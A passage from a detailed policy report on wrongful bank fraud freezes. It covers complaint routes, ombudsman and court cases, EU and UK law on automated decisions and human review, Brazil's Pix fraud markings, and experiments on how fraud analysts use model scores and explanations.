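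The cases also can't show how often such failures happen. Regulators are more likely to investigate when a freeze affects many people, lasts a long time or attracts political attention. Two of the three US cases involved unemployment benefits during a pandemic, when both fraud and the number of new cardholders had risen sharply. A wrongful freeze that a bank lifts within a couple of hours is unlikely to appear in an enforcement order. A small bank that keeps a few customers waiting for months may also escape attention, so an estimate based on the published cases could be too high or too low.

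The orders also give a one-sided account of the freezes' harms and benefits. Under US law, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. The CFPB concluded that the freezes at Bank of America and Wells Fargo met this test, as did U.S. Bank's failure to give customers an adequate and timely way to regain access. But it published no estimate of how much fraud the freezes prevented at any of the three banks. Because the banks settled, no court tested the findings.

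## How a customer can contest a freeze

Customers in the US enforcement cases received compensation because regulators intervened. A customer with a frozen payment has to start with the bank, which can often release the money within hours. Ombudsmen and courts take much longer, and the payment has usually gone through or failed by the time they decide. The table shows the UK route for a fraud freeze.

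| Step | Who decides | Time | Power to release the money | What the customer learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of a delayed payment | Bank's fraud team | By the end of the next business day | Yes | The reason, and what the bank needs |
| Call or identity check | Usually the fraud team | Minutes to days | Yes | The result, but seldom the fraud criteria |
| Senior review | Supervisor | No general deadline | Yes | The result |
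| Formal complaint | Bank's complaints team | 15 business days or eight weeks | Yes, through the bank | A written answer |
| Ombudsman | Investigator, then an ombudsman | Often months | Can order a release or compensation | A written decision |
| Court | Judge | Months or years | Can order payment or damages | Evidence that comes out in the case |

The law can prevent a release at any of these steps, for example while the bank waits for consent under the Proceeds of Crime Act.

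### The notice, the call and the senior reviewer

When a UK firm delays a payment under the four-day power, the FCA wants it to explain its suspicion to the payer, even if the firm has no questions for them. The FCA also expects the firm to tell the payer once it has decided whether to send the money, unless the tipping-off rules forbid this. It thinks the firm will probably need branch staff or a phone service to answer questions in real time. The notice deadline doesn't apply to incoming money, but the FCA still expects the firm to communicate with the account holder and to have a process for cases outside its normal procedures.

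A customer who calls the bank may reach someone who can't release the payment, and can then ask that person to pass the case to somebody who can. The FCA's guidance doesn't entitle the customer to a supervisor's decision or set a deadline for one, so apart from any rights against automated decisions, the customer depends on the bank's own procedures. The request is more likely to succeed if the supervisor gets new evidence, such as the result of the bank's own call to the house buyer's solicitor.

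### Two blocked payments

In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-4871990*, two joint account holders at Halifax visited a branch a few days before a large purchase to tell the bank about it, hoping to prevent a block. The fraud system blocked the payment anyway. When they phoned the fraud team, the agent still suspected fraud, would not release the payment and sent them to a branch to prove their identity.

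The customers arrived shortly before the branch closed. Staff could check their identity but had to reach the fraud team to unblock the payment, and the phone queue was too long to get through before closing time. The customers came back the next morning and the payment went through. The ombudsman describes the fraud agent as unwilling to release the payment, so the agent may have had the authority to release it. A direct line from the branch to the fraud team would probably have saved the customers a night's wait.

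Halifax first paid the customers £100 for poor service and wrong information, plus £18 for travel. During the ombudsman service's investigation, it offered another £250. The ombudsman upheld the complaint but required Halifax to pay only the £250 it had already offered. He concluded that the block was fair and that the agent had acted reasonably, though the agent should have warned the customers that it might be too late to release the payment that day. He rejected a claim for lost income, partly because the service doesn't treat one person's time as more valuable than another's.

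Halifax explained to the ombudsman in detail why the agent was suspicious. He accepted the explanation and did not expect Halifax to share it with the customers, because doing so would reveal how the bank detects fraud. That is a good reason for secrecy, but the customers lost the argument about the agent's decision without being able to answer the bank's evidence.

In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-4797599*, a Santander customer tried to send £25,000 to a solicitor for a house purchase. She had told the bank about the purchase in advance, but its fraud system still blocked the payment. On the phone, she suggested that the agent send it again. The agent worried about paying twice and advised her to wait a few hours for the fraud team to finish its checks. The solicitor received the money later that day.

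The ombudsman did not uphold her complaint. He said that a bank generally can't approve a payment in advance, because a criminal might attempt a fraud at about the same time. He added that she would have been glad of the block if she had been the victim of a £25,000 scam. In his view, a cautious system that usually causes little inconvenience is better than one that misses more fraud.

This argument is convincing when the delay lasts a few hours, but much weaker when the customer misses a completion date, because the harm is no longer small. The argument also leaves out how many genuine payments the bank blocks for each fraud it stops, so the reasoning would have been the same whether 5% or 50% of the payments Santander stopped were fraudulent. The same ombudsman wrote both decisions around mid-2024 and used some of the same passages, so they aren't two independent opinions.

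The ombudsman considered both blocks fair even though both customers' payments were genuine. A customer therefore has little chance of winning a complaint just by showing that the system was wrong. An avoidable delay after the block is a better ground. In DRN 4919193, the earlier case of the lost deposit, the problem was that the bank took too long to review the account.

### The formal complaint and the ombudsman

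Under UK complaint rules, a bank has 15 business days to answer most complaints about payment services, or 35 in exceptional circumstances. It has eight weeks for most other complaints. A payment hold is limited to four days and ends well before any of these deadlines, so a complaint about one usually concerns compensation. A complaint about a freeze on the whole account may still lead to a release.

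A customer who is unhappy with the answer, or doesn't get one in time, can go to the ombudsman service for free. They normally have to do so within six months of the bank's final response. An investigator gives an opinion first, and either side can then ask an ombudsman for a final decision. The ombudsman decides what is fair and reasonable, and under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 can order the bank to pay compensation or take other steps, such as releasing money. The decision binds both sides if the customer accepts it, and a customer who rejects it can still go to court.

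In April to June 2026, the Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) closed 51% of cases within three months of starting its investigation, up from 46% a year earlier. The three months don't include any time a case waited for an investigation to start. If the bank takes 15 business days to answer and the investigation takes three months, the customer waits almost four months, plus any wait for the investigation to start.

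In the same quarter, the service received 8,900 complaints about current accounts, and fraud and scams accounted for half of the cases. It did not give a separate figure for blocked payments or frozen accounts in this release. The fraud cases presumably include many complaints that a bank failed to stop a payment.

The service upheld 26% of complaints across all products, or 30% excluding those about motor finance commission. Even a separate figure for freezes would be a poor measure of how often banks freeze genuine payments, because the service counts a case as upheld if the outcome changes in the customer's favour. The Halifax case counts as upheld even though the ombudsman thought the block was fair. The payment in the Santander case was genuine, but that case does not count as upheld.

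### What the compensation covers

A UK firm that uses the four-day power must reimburse the customer for interest and charges directly caused by the delay, even if its suspicion was reasonable and whether or not it eventually makes the payment. The FCA's example is a late payment from a current account to a credit card, for which the current-account provider must refund the interest and charges on the card.

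Suppose a bank delays a £2,000 credit card payment and the card company charges a £12 late fee and £9 in interest. The bank owes the customer £21, but not any profit the customer could have made by investing the £2,000. The delayed money still counts as part of the customer's account balance when interest is calculated, so a saver shouldn't lose interest on it.

The house buyer's costs are harder to classify. Suppose the bank holds her £180,000 from the Friday when the purchase is due to complete until the following Tuesday, and her contract charges 8% a year for late completion. The bank has to cover the interest, which is about £39 a day, or £158 for four days. If she also pays £600 to rebook the removal firm, the bank could argue that this is a wider loss, not a charge for late payment.

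The rule lets a customer recover interest and charges without proving fault, but it covers only delays under the four-day power. A customer whose whole account is frozen for six weeks, or who wants more than interest and charges, has to show the ombudsman or a court that the bank acted wrongly or unfairly. The ombudsman can then also award money for distress and other financial losses.

These rules also affect how much a wrongful freeze costs the bank. In the earlier example, a wrongful freeze cost the bank £5 and a missed fraud cost it £1,000, so its threshold was 0.5%. If one in 20 customers whose payments were wrongly frozen complained and received £250, the average cost of a wrongful freeze would rise by £12.50 to £17.50. The threshold would then rise to 1.7%, and the bank would freeze fewer genuine payments.

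But the £250 in the Halifax case was for poor service. If the staff had given clear information and released the payment the same evening, Halifax would probably have owed nothing for blocking it. Decisions like this encourage banks to handle freezes better, but give them little reason to freeze fewer payments by mistake.

### Going to court

*Shah v HSBC Private Bank* is a leading English case on banks delaying payments they find suspicious. In 2006 and 2007, HSBC delayed several transfers for its customer Jayesh Shah while it reported a suspicion of money laundering and waited for official consent. It would not give him a full explanation. One of the payments was for a former employee in Zimbabwe. Shah said the employee reported him to the authorities there, who investigated Shah and seized his investments. He and his wife claimed more than $300 million from the bank.

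HSBC at first won without a trial. In 2010, the Court of Appeal decided that the bank had to prove it had really been suspicious, not simply assert it. After a trial, the High Court dismissed Shah's claim in 2012. The judge accepted that the bank's suspicion was genuine. He also held that its contract with Shah contained an implied term allowing it to refuse a payment while it suspected money laundering and did not have consent. The bank had no duty to tell Shah more about its reasons.

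The suspicion had to be genuine but did not have to rest on reasonable grounds, so it is very hard for a customer to win even if the suspicion turns out to be mistaken. The house buyer would have a stronger case if her bank delayed her payment on suspicion of fraud by someone else, because the four-day power requires reasonable grounds with an objective basis. She could ask the court to examine those grounds, which Shah could not do in the same way.

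Shah waited more than five years for a judgment, so a lawsuit is not a practical way to get a payment released. A court can sometimes give an urgent order, but this doesn't help much when the bank needs consent to pay. In *K Ltd v National Westminster Bank* (2006), the Court of Appeal refused to order a payment that the bank suspected involved criminal money, because making it without consent could have been a crime. In an ordinary fraud case, a court could order the bank to pay, but a four-day hold will often end before the customer can get a hearing.

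A customer who sues for losses usually has to show that the bank could have foreseen them. Telling the bank about a completion date in advance did not prevent the block in either ombudsman case, but it could help prove that the bank knew what a delay might cost.

### Contesting a fraud marking on Pix

In Brazil, an institution can mark a customer as a suspected fraudster in the directory that institutions consult before sending a Pix payment. According to the Pix rules cited by Zeimarani and colleagues, an institution that marks a customer, or accepts a fraud report against them, must reject every Pix payment to or from that customer except returns of earlier payments. In slides for an industry forum, Banco Central do Brasil (2025) confirms the underlying rule that the payer's institution must reject a payment on a well-founded suspicion of fraud instead of holding it for review.

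A marking lasts five years, and other institutions can see it when they check the recipient of a payment. They don't have to reject all the customer's payments because of it, but a mistaken marking at one institution can lead to freezes or refusals elsewhere. The rule covers only Pix, so it doesn't by itself stop the customer from using a card or withdrawing cash.

The central bank's Resolution 587, published on 18 September 2026, gives customers a way to contest these markings. JC's *Pix passa a ter exclusão imediata como penalidade* (2026) reports that the institution responsible for the marking must provide a channel for questions and requests for review. The institution must answer a request within seven days and cancel the marking if it finds no grounds for the suspicion. It must also keep a record of the reasons for its decision.

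Under the rule, the same institution makes and cancels the marking, so the customer doesn't need to persuade an outside body, unlike Bank of America's cardholders in California, who did. The disadvantage is that the institution reviews its own decision. In a related rule on rejecting payments, Banco Central do Brasil lets each institution choose its own factors for assessing a well-founded suspicion. If institutions also choose their own factors for markings, a customer could find it hard to know what evidence would change the result. JC also doesn't mention any automatic cancellation if the institution misses the seven-day deadline.

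For now, the larger problem is that customers may not know about the marking. They already have a right to a review, but the duty to tell them about that right and when the marking was made starts only on 1 February 2027. Until then, a shopkeeper may find out only when her customers' payments fail.

The institution's seven days to answer start when she requests a review, not when the marking is made. If she takes 20 days to discover the marking and the institution takes all seven to answer, she can't receive Pix payments there for 27 days. At R$800 a day, customers would have to pay R$21,600 in some other way or shop elsewhere. With prompt notice, she could request a review on the first day, and the amount affected would be at most R$5,600.

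### US rules on payment errors

Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, gives US customers the right to have certain payment errors investigated. These include unauthorised transfers, transfers of the wrong amount, transfers missing from a statement and bookkeeping mistakes by the bank. The customer generally has to report the error within 60 days of the bank sending the statement on which it first appears.

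The bank usually has ten business days to investigate. It can take up to 45 days if it provisionally credits the disputed money to the customer's account, and longer for new accounts and some card payments. It must correct an error within one business day of finding it.

A freeze is not on the list of errors, so reporting one does not by itself trigger the ten-day deadline. A bank that freezes $2,000 but still shows the correct balance has not transferred the wrong amount or made a bookkeeping mistake. If a thief took $500 before the freeze, the bank must investigate the theft, but the rules set no deadline for releasing the remaining money.

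Another part of the Act can help when a freeze stops an electronic payment, because it makes a bank liable for damage caused by failing to make a properly instructed transfer on time. This could cover more than the interest and charges that UK firms must pay for a delay. But the bank's duty depends on the terms of the account, which commonly allow it to delay or refuse suspicious payments. The customer may also have to sue, so a claim is unlikely to get the money released before the rent is due.

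### Whether a late remedy repairs the harm

Compensation can make up for a small, measurable loss. If the house buyer pays £158 in interest and the bank refunds it three months later, she is only slightly worse off than if the payment had arrived on time.

A freeze can make a house buyer miss the completion date. Under the standard conditions used in most house sales in England and Wales, the seller can then give notice requiring completion within ten working days. If the buyer still doesn't pay, the seller can end the contract and keep the deposit. A four-day hold should normally end before this happens, but an account freeze lasting several weeks may not.

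Suppose the buyer loses a £30,000 deposit and an ombudsman orders the bank to refund it four months later. By then, the seller may have sold the house to someone else, and the buyer may have been unable to buy another home without the deposit. If she wanted a £300,000 house and similar homes have become 2% more expensive, she needs another £6,000. The ombudsman could include the £6,000 in the award, but she would have to show that the bank treated her unfairly and that this caused the loss.

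A missed rent payment may involve much less money but leave the customer with less time. Suppose a bank freezes a tenant's account for six weeks when she owes £900 in rent. If she borrows the £900 for those six weeks from a payday lender at the UK maximum of 0.8% a day, the interest comes to about £302. The bank can repay the interest if an ombudsman decides the freeze was unfair, but until then she has to pay it herself.

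If nobody will lend her the money, she falls behind on the rent. A later award can clear the debt, but it can't undo weeks without money for food or make a landlord renew a tenancy. Access to £900 on the day the rent is due would help her more than a refund and an extra £250 four months later.

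## Whether the law requires a reviewer who can change the outcome

A right to have the freeze reviewed by someone who can release the money could help a customer before the loss occurs. Data-protection law in the EU and the UK comes closest to providing this right. It restricts important decisions that software makes alone, and regulators in both places think a person who can't change a decision isn't meaningfully involved in it. Unlike the US order that stops Bank of America from freezing benefit cards on a filter's result alone, these rules apply to every firm. But they don't require the analyst who reads the alert to have release authority, as long as someone else has it and uses it properly.

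### The test in Article 22

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union set out the test in the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. Three conditions must all hold:

- there is a decision about a person;
- the decision rests solely on automated processing, which includes profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict someone's behaviour;
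- the decision has legal effects for the person or affects them to a similarly significant degree.

The Court treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a firm has to comply even if no customer complains. The GDPR protects only natural persons, so a sole trader with a frozen account can rely on it but a company can't.

An automatic freeze very probably counts as a decision. The Court reads the word broadly, and a decision may include a "measure" according to the GDPR's recitals, which explain the purpose of its articles. In SCHUFA, the Court rejected the argument that a credit score is only a preparatory step before a decision. A bank could make a similar argument about a hold on a payment, and the Court has not ruled on payment holds.

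### Holds, account freezes and declines

The effect of a freeze depends mostly on how long it lasts and what the customer needed the money for. In 2017, the Article 29 Working Party, which then brought together Europe's data-protection authorities, published its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling*. Under the guidelines, the question is whether a decision could significantly affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a prolonged impact, or lead to exclusion or discrimination.

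An account freeze that lasts for weeks should easily meet this condition. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, gives a nearly identical example: an automatic freeze on a bank account because of possible fraud "can be a significant decision", since it affects the person's finances and may cause other problems.

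A 20-minute hold on a €60 purchase is unlikely to qualify, but a four-day hold on the house buyer's £180,000 probably would if it made her miss completion. The bank's software may not be able to identify which large payments have a deadline. If a firm can't confidently separate the people who will be significantly affected from those who won't, the ICO advises it to apply the safeguards to everyone.

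A hold might also have a legal effect. According to the IAPP's *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR*, a summary by an association of privacy professionals, the Working Party counts effects on contractual rights as legal effects. The customer could argue that the hold suspends her right to have her order carried out. The bank could answer that this right was never unconditional, because the account terms allow it to delay suspicious payments. Neither SCHUFA nor the guidelines settle this.

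The legal case for requiring a reviewer who can change the outcome is usually weakest for a single declined payment, because the customer keeps the money and can often pay another way. The case is stronger if the bank keeps refusing a tenant's rent payment and she has no other account.

### An analyst who can read but not release

Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* reports that the guidelines require human oversight to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have "the authority and competence to change the decision" and must thoroughly assess the relevant data. The IAPP adds that a firm can't avoid the prohibition by having employees rubber-stamp the software's results.

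An analyst who can only recommend release doesn't have the authority to change the outcome. If a supervisor considers the recommendation and can act on it, the firm can still argue that a human made the decision. The Working Party's guidelines don't bind the courts, but the European Data Protection Board, which replaced the Working Party, endorsed them in 2018.

The system normally stops the money before anyone sees the alert, so it helps to treat the freeze as two decisions. The first, to stop the payment, is fully automated, whatever permissions the analyst has. The second, to keep the money frozen, may involve a person. The table applies the guidelines to the second decision, and its answers are inferences from those guidelines, not court rulings.

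| What happens after the automatic freeze | Is the decision to keep the money frozen solely automated? |
|---|---|
| An analyst with release authority examines the case | Probably not |
| An analyst recommends release, and a supervisor examines the case and decides | Probably not |
| An analyst recommends release, but nobody with authority looks at the case | Probably |
| An employee with authority confirms every freeze without examining it | Probably |
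| The hold expires before anyone reviews it, and the system refuses the payment | Yes |

The automated decision probably has no significant effect if an analyst with release authority examines the payment after ten minutes, because it has lasted only that long. But if nobody with that authority looks at the payment for three weeks, the software has in practice kept the customer from her money all that time.

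In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown that their involvement was much more than symbolic. The case concerned access to work, not payments, but a bank that relies on a nominal review could face the same difficulty.

### Scores that another firm relies on

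SCHUFA is a German agency that sells credit scores. It gave a lender negative information about a woman the Court calls OQ, and the lender then refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. The agency told her her score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it considered a trade secret. It added that the lenders made the actual decisions.

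The CJEU held that calculating a credit score is an automated decision when a firm "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the customer would struggle to get an explanation, because the agency could say it had not made the decision and the bank would not know how the agency had calculated the score.

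The same reasoning could apply when a bank buys fraud scores from another company. Suppose the bank freezes all 1,000 payments that score above 90, and its analysts later release 950 of them. The score determined every initial freeze but only a small share of the final outcomes. A customer would have a better argument about the initial freeze than about the bank's final decision, if the freeze itself affected her significantly.

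SCHUFA matters less when the bank runs its own model, because the bank is then responsible for both the score and the freeze, and Article 22 can apply to the bank directly. The position is similar if a vendor calculates scores only on the bank's instructions. The Court didn't consider whether fraud prevention justifies different treatment, so applying SCHUFA to fraud scores is an argument by analogy.

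### How much the bank has to explain

In the second case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit standing as too low. The CJEU's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that she was entitled to an explanation that let her understand and challenge the decision.

According to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025), the company has to describe the "procedure and principles" it applied so that the customer can understand which of her data it used. In the judgment itself, *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the CJEU explained that sending her a complex formula would not be enough. The company might instead tell her how far the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.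 If it believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a data-protection authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

The ruling concerns the GDPR's right of access, which covers the logic of any automated decision within Article 22. A customer whose account has been frozen for weeks because of a fraud score therefore has a good argument that she can ask for the same kind of explanation.

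This kind of explanation can help criminals evade fraud controls. If the bank tells the house buyer that it would not have held her payment had she sent the same payee £500 a month earlier, she learns why she looked suspicious, but criminals could use the same information and have a victim send a small payment first. The bank could safely tell her that the payee was new and the amount unusually large, since she already knows both facts, and keep the exact cutoffs secret.

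The GDPR also allows EU or national law to restrict these rights where this is necessary and proportionate to prevent crime. A bank needs such a law and can't create an exemption in its own policy. In the Halifax case, the ombudsman saw the bank's evidence but did not expect the bank to share it with the customers. Under the Court's procedure for trade secrets, an authority or court also sees the disputed material, but it then decides how much the customer receives.

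### Exceptions and safeguards

A bank can make a solely automated decision with significant effects if one of three exceptions applies. One exception, the customer's explicit consent, is of little use against fraud because consent must be voluntary and a criminal would refuse it.

A bank is more likely to argue that automatic freezes are necessary to perform its contract with the customer. Instant euro payments must arrive within ten seconds, so no analyst could examine a suspicious one in time, and the bank has a strong case for letting software stop it. The guidelines define necessity narrowly, however, and an automated decision doesn't qualify if the firm could achieve the same aim less intrusively. If an account has been frozen for more than two weeks without review, the bank will find this argument much harder to make, because it has had time to find a reviewer.

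The remaining exception covers decisions that EU or national law authorises, if that law also contains suitable safeguards. The GDPR's recitals mention fraud monitoring as a purpose such a law might serve, but a recital doesn't authorise anything by itself. Existing EU payment rules require banks to monitor transactions for fraud, but it is debatable whether that duty also authorises them to freeze an account without human involvement.

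Under every exception, the customer must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 states these rights only for the contract and consent exceptions, but in SCHUFA the CJEU held that a law authorising automated decisions must include them too. A bank that qualifies for an exception therefore still needs somebody who can review the freeze. According to the guidelines, that reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and must consider any new information from the customer.

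The GDPR doesn't require this person to be on the first line or available the same day. A firm must act on a request without undue delay and within one month, which it can extend by two more months for complex or numerous requests. If the house buyer asks for human intervention on the day her bank holds the payment, the bank could meet the one-month limit and still answer too late for her purchase.

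### The UK rules since February 2026

The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 (Leiu, 2026, *Automated decision-making*). Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. EU law leaves the concept of meaningful human involvement to guidelines and case law.

The Act is looser in other respects. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* (2026), the regulator describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards". For most personal data, a bank no longer needs one of the three exceptions, but it must tell the customer about a significant automated decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions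 apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or religion.

The bank also needs a general legal basis for using the data. UK law now recognises crime prevention as a legitimate interest that a firm can rely on without weighing it against the customer's interests. But the ICO says firms can't use this basis for significant automated decisions. A bank that relies on its ordinary legitimate interests instead must consider how automatic freezes affect customers.

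The ICO's draft lists five things a person should do or have for their involvement to be meaningful:

- assess the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
- take account of the relevant data and factors.

An analyst in Oracle's "four-eyes" workflow can influence the outcome by recommending release, but only the supervisor can change it, so the supervisor needs to meet the other conditions too. The ICO expects this in every case, so a bank can't rely on a supervisor who spot-checks one freeze in 50.

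A reviewer must also be involved before the firm applies the decision to the customer. On this view, an automatic account freeze is solely automated even if an excellent analyst reviews it an hour later. That later review is a safeguard, and a prompt release may show that the freeze did not have a significant effect.

The draft may leave a gap for simple rules. The ICO doesn't regard a system as making its own decision when it only applies a rule set by a person, such as which cards a shop accepts. A bank might argue that this also covers a rule that holds every transfer above £10,000. If that argument succeeded, a customer stopped by the rule would have weaker rights than one stopped by a machine-learning score, although both would be without their money. The argument would be weaker if the rule also used the customer's past behaviour.

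An analyst who has the authority to release payments but is afraid to use it creates a different legal problem. In 2019, the ICO advised that reviewers should feel confident that they won't be penalised for overriding an AI system (Data Protection Report, *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making*, 2019). It also warned that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its results. A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that reviewers failed to assess the results, since the system may be right. The bank therefore needs records of what its reviewers examined.

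The definition in the Act is binding, but the ICO's views on timing, spot checks and simple rules could still change. The ICO published the 2026 draft for consultation on 31 March, and its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says that a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions will follow. UK courts can consider the two EU rulings but don't have to follow them, because both came after the UK left the EU. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

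### The AI Act's exception for fraud detection

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, reserves many of its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems, including those listed in an annex. One entry covers AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness or sets their credit scores, but it excludes systems used to detect financial fraud. A bank's fraud model is therefore not high-risk under that entry.

Most payment controls therefore fall outside the Act's human-oversight duty. High-risk systems must be designed so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse their output. The firm using such a system must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A bank with a high-risk system would struggle to comply if none of its overseers could reverse a result, although it could still choose supervisors rather than first-line analysts as overseers.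 The Act's right to an explanation also applies only to decisions based on listed high-risk systems.

The exception depends on what the system is for. If a bank used one score both to stop suspicious payments and to cut customers' overdrafts, the second use would look much more like an assessment of creditworthiness. The AI Act also leaves the GDPR in place, so a fraud freeze outside the oversight duty can still breach Article 22 of the GDPR.

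### The EU Payment Services Regulation

The EU is also close to adopting a Payment Services Regulation, which would change when firms stop payments and what customers can expect afterwards. The Council of the EU adopted its position on 29 October 2026, according to The Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026). The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) reports that the European Parliament's economic committee then backed the text by 45 votes to two, and that the full Parliament is provisionally due to vote on 14 December 2026. Most of the regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force, probably between November 2028 and January 2029.

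Under the new rules, a recipient's bank that has "objectively justified reasons to suspect" fraud could withhold an incoming payment from the account holder and return it to the payer's bank, according to the software vendor Finologee. A mismatch between the payee's name and the account is not enough by itself. Fintech News Switzerland describes a stronger rule, under which the recipient's bank must freeze suspicious payments. The two sources may be describing different parts of the mechanism, since Finologee presents the power to return money as only the first of two levels.

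Banks will also have more reason to stop payments. According to Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*, a law-firm note, the regulation links failures in transaction monitoring to refunds. A bank would have to refund the full amount when a criminal impersonates it and the customer promptly reports the fraud to the bank and the police. Banks would also share information about suspected fraud, but The Legal 500 notes that they would have to assess it before using it in decisions about a customer relationship.

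Fintech News Switzerland also reports that the regulation ensures access to human customer support. That would help a customer who can't get past a chatbot, but it may not entitle them to speak to someone with the authority to release the payment.

### Whether fraud controls should be exempt

Supporters of an exemption can argue that instant payments move so fast that banks would have to let more fraud through if a person had to examine every payment before the system could stop it. Detailed explanations could also help criminals avoid detection. The European Banking Federation's submission *Automated individual decision-making and profiling* (2017) argues that people are often biased and that automated decisions can be fairer and more accurate. It discusses automated decisions in general, and favors a right to object to them over a full prohibition.

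Opponents can reply that a mistaken fraud freeze may do more immediate harm than a refused loan, because it takes away money the customer already has. *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, by the lawyer Thomas Helbing, connects Article 22 with human dignity and describes its purpose as protecting people from becoming the mere object of a machine's decision. This concern is greater for fraud controls if most of the people they stop are honest, as the Pix arithmetic suggests.

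The argument from speed justifies an automatic stop, but it weakens with every hour the money stays frozen. At the illustrative rates used for Pix, a bank stops about 10,500 of every 10 million payments. Reviewing them at six minutes each takes 1,050 hours of staff time, whether or not the analysts can release the money. A legal duty to have someone with release authority review each lasting freeze would therefore add little to the costs of a bank that already examines its alerts, though it would add a risk of bribery and the time of any second approver. The duty would cost much more for a bank that freezes accounts without reviewing them.

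## How well human reviewers correct the system

Giving reviewers release authority helps customers only if the reviewers can tell legitimate payments from fraudulent ones. A reviewer who releases every held payment frees honest customers' money but also sends the fraudulent payments to criminals.

To judge how well reviewers correct the system, a firm needs to know the share of legitimate held payments they release, the share of held frauds they release, and how long they take per case. Overall accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct, hides the trade-off between the first two. Suppose a bank holds 100 payments, 15 of them fraudulent. A reviewer who releases everything without looking is right 85% of the time. Another reviewer, who releases 70 of the 85 legitimate payments and stops 12 of the 15 frauds, is right only 82% of the time, but most banks would much prefer the second reviewer's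 work.

### Experiments with professional fraud analysts

Two experiments tested whether analysts make better decisions when the software explains its risk score. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) reports the first. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) reports the second, which was meant to correct weaknesses in the first one's design. Both teams included researchers from Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software.

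The same three professional analysts took part in both experiments and reviewed real card payments made to a large online retailer in late 2019. The retailer's model scored payments from 0 to 1,000. The system approved those below 500 and declined those above 617, and the analysts mostly reviewed payments in between, where the model was least certain.

The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then the data with the risk score, and finally the data and score with an explanation. The explanation listed the six facts about the payment that had most affected the score, marked in red if they raised it and green if they lowered it. Three common methods, LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, produced the explanations.

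Jesus and colleagues chose 1,300 payments so that half were fraudulent, a far higher share than the analysts would normally see. Amarasinghe and colleagues kept the actual fraud rate of 15% and used 500 payments in each of seven conditions. They also let analysts escalate a payment to a senior colleague, as they could at work, and counted every escalated payment as correctly decided. Two of the conditions used fake explanations, made up of random facts or irrelevant ones such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp.

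| Experiment and information shown | Legitimate payments released | Frauds released | Accuracy | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jesus and colleagues: data only | 84% | 64% | 62% | 60 |
| Jesus and colleagues: data and score | 80% | 75% | 51% | 45 |
| Jesus and colleagues: data, score and explanation | 87–90% | 69–74% | 57–60% | 43–50 |
| Amarasinghe and colleagues: data only | 81% | 51% | 77% | 79 |
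| Amarasinghe and colleagues: data and score | 88% | 51% | 82% | 51 |
| Amarasinghe and colleagues: data, score and explanation | 88–92% | 60–62% | 81–83% | 58–67 |
| Amarasinghe and colleagues: data, score and fake explanation | about 90% | 61–70% | 81–83% | 56–62 |

Explanations did not significantly improve the analysts' decisions compared with the score alone in either experiment. In the second experiment, the explanations made the analysts slower, and the real ones worked about as well as the fake ones. Yet the analysts were sure of their decision 12% of the time with data only, 24% with the score, and 27–36% with a real explanation. A bank that asks its analysts whether they like a new tool could therefore wrongly conclude that it works.

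Seeing the score lowered analysts' accuracy from 62% to 51% in the first experiment but raised it from 77% to 82% in the second. The first experiment had only 200 payments per condition, and neither the change in frauds released nor the change in legitimate payments released was statistically significant on its own. The analysts may also have expected far less fraud than the artificial sample contained. The second experiment is the better guide because its fraud rate was realistic and its samples were larger.

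The score also made the analysts in the second experiment 28 seconds faster per case, but about 22 of those seconds came from fewer escalations. The researchers added ten minutes for each escalated payment, and the escalation rate fell from 5.9% to 2.2%.

Three analysts are too few to show how analysts in general perform. They also saw the conditions in a fixed order, so practice may have affected the results. One said the experiment was much less stressful than real work because there were fewer payments to review in the time allowed. At work, the analysts also receive regular feedback on their mistakes, which might have taught them to use the explanations better.

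### What the results mean for release authority

The analysts in the second experiment scored below 85% accuracy in all seven conditions. If accuracy were the only measure, the retailer would have done better to release everything.

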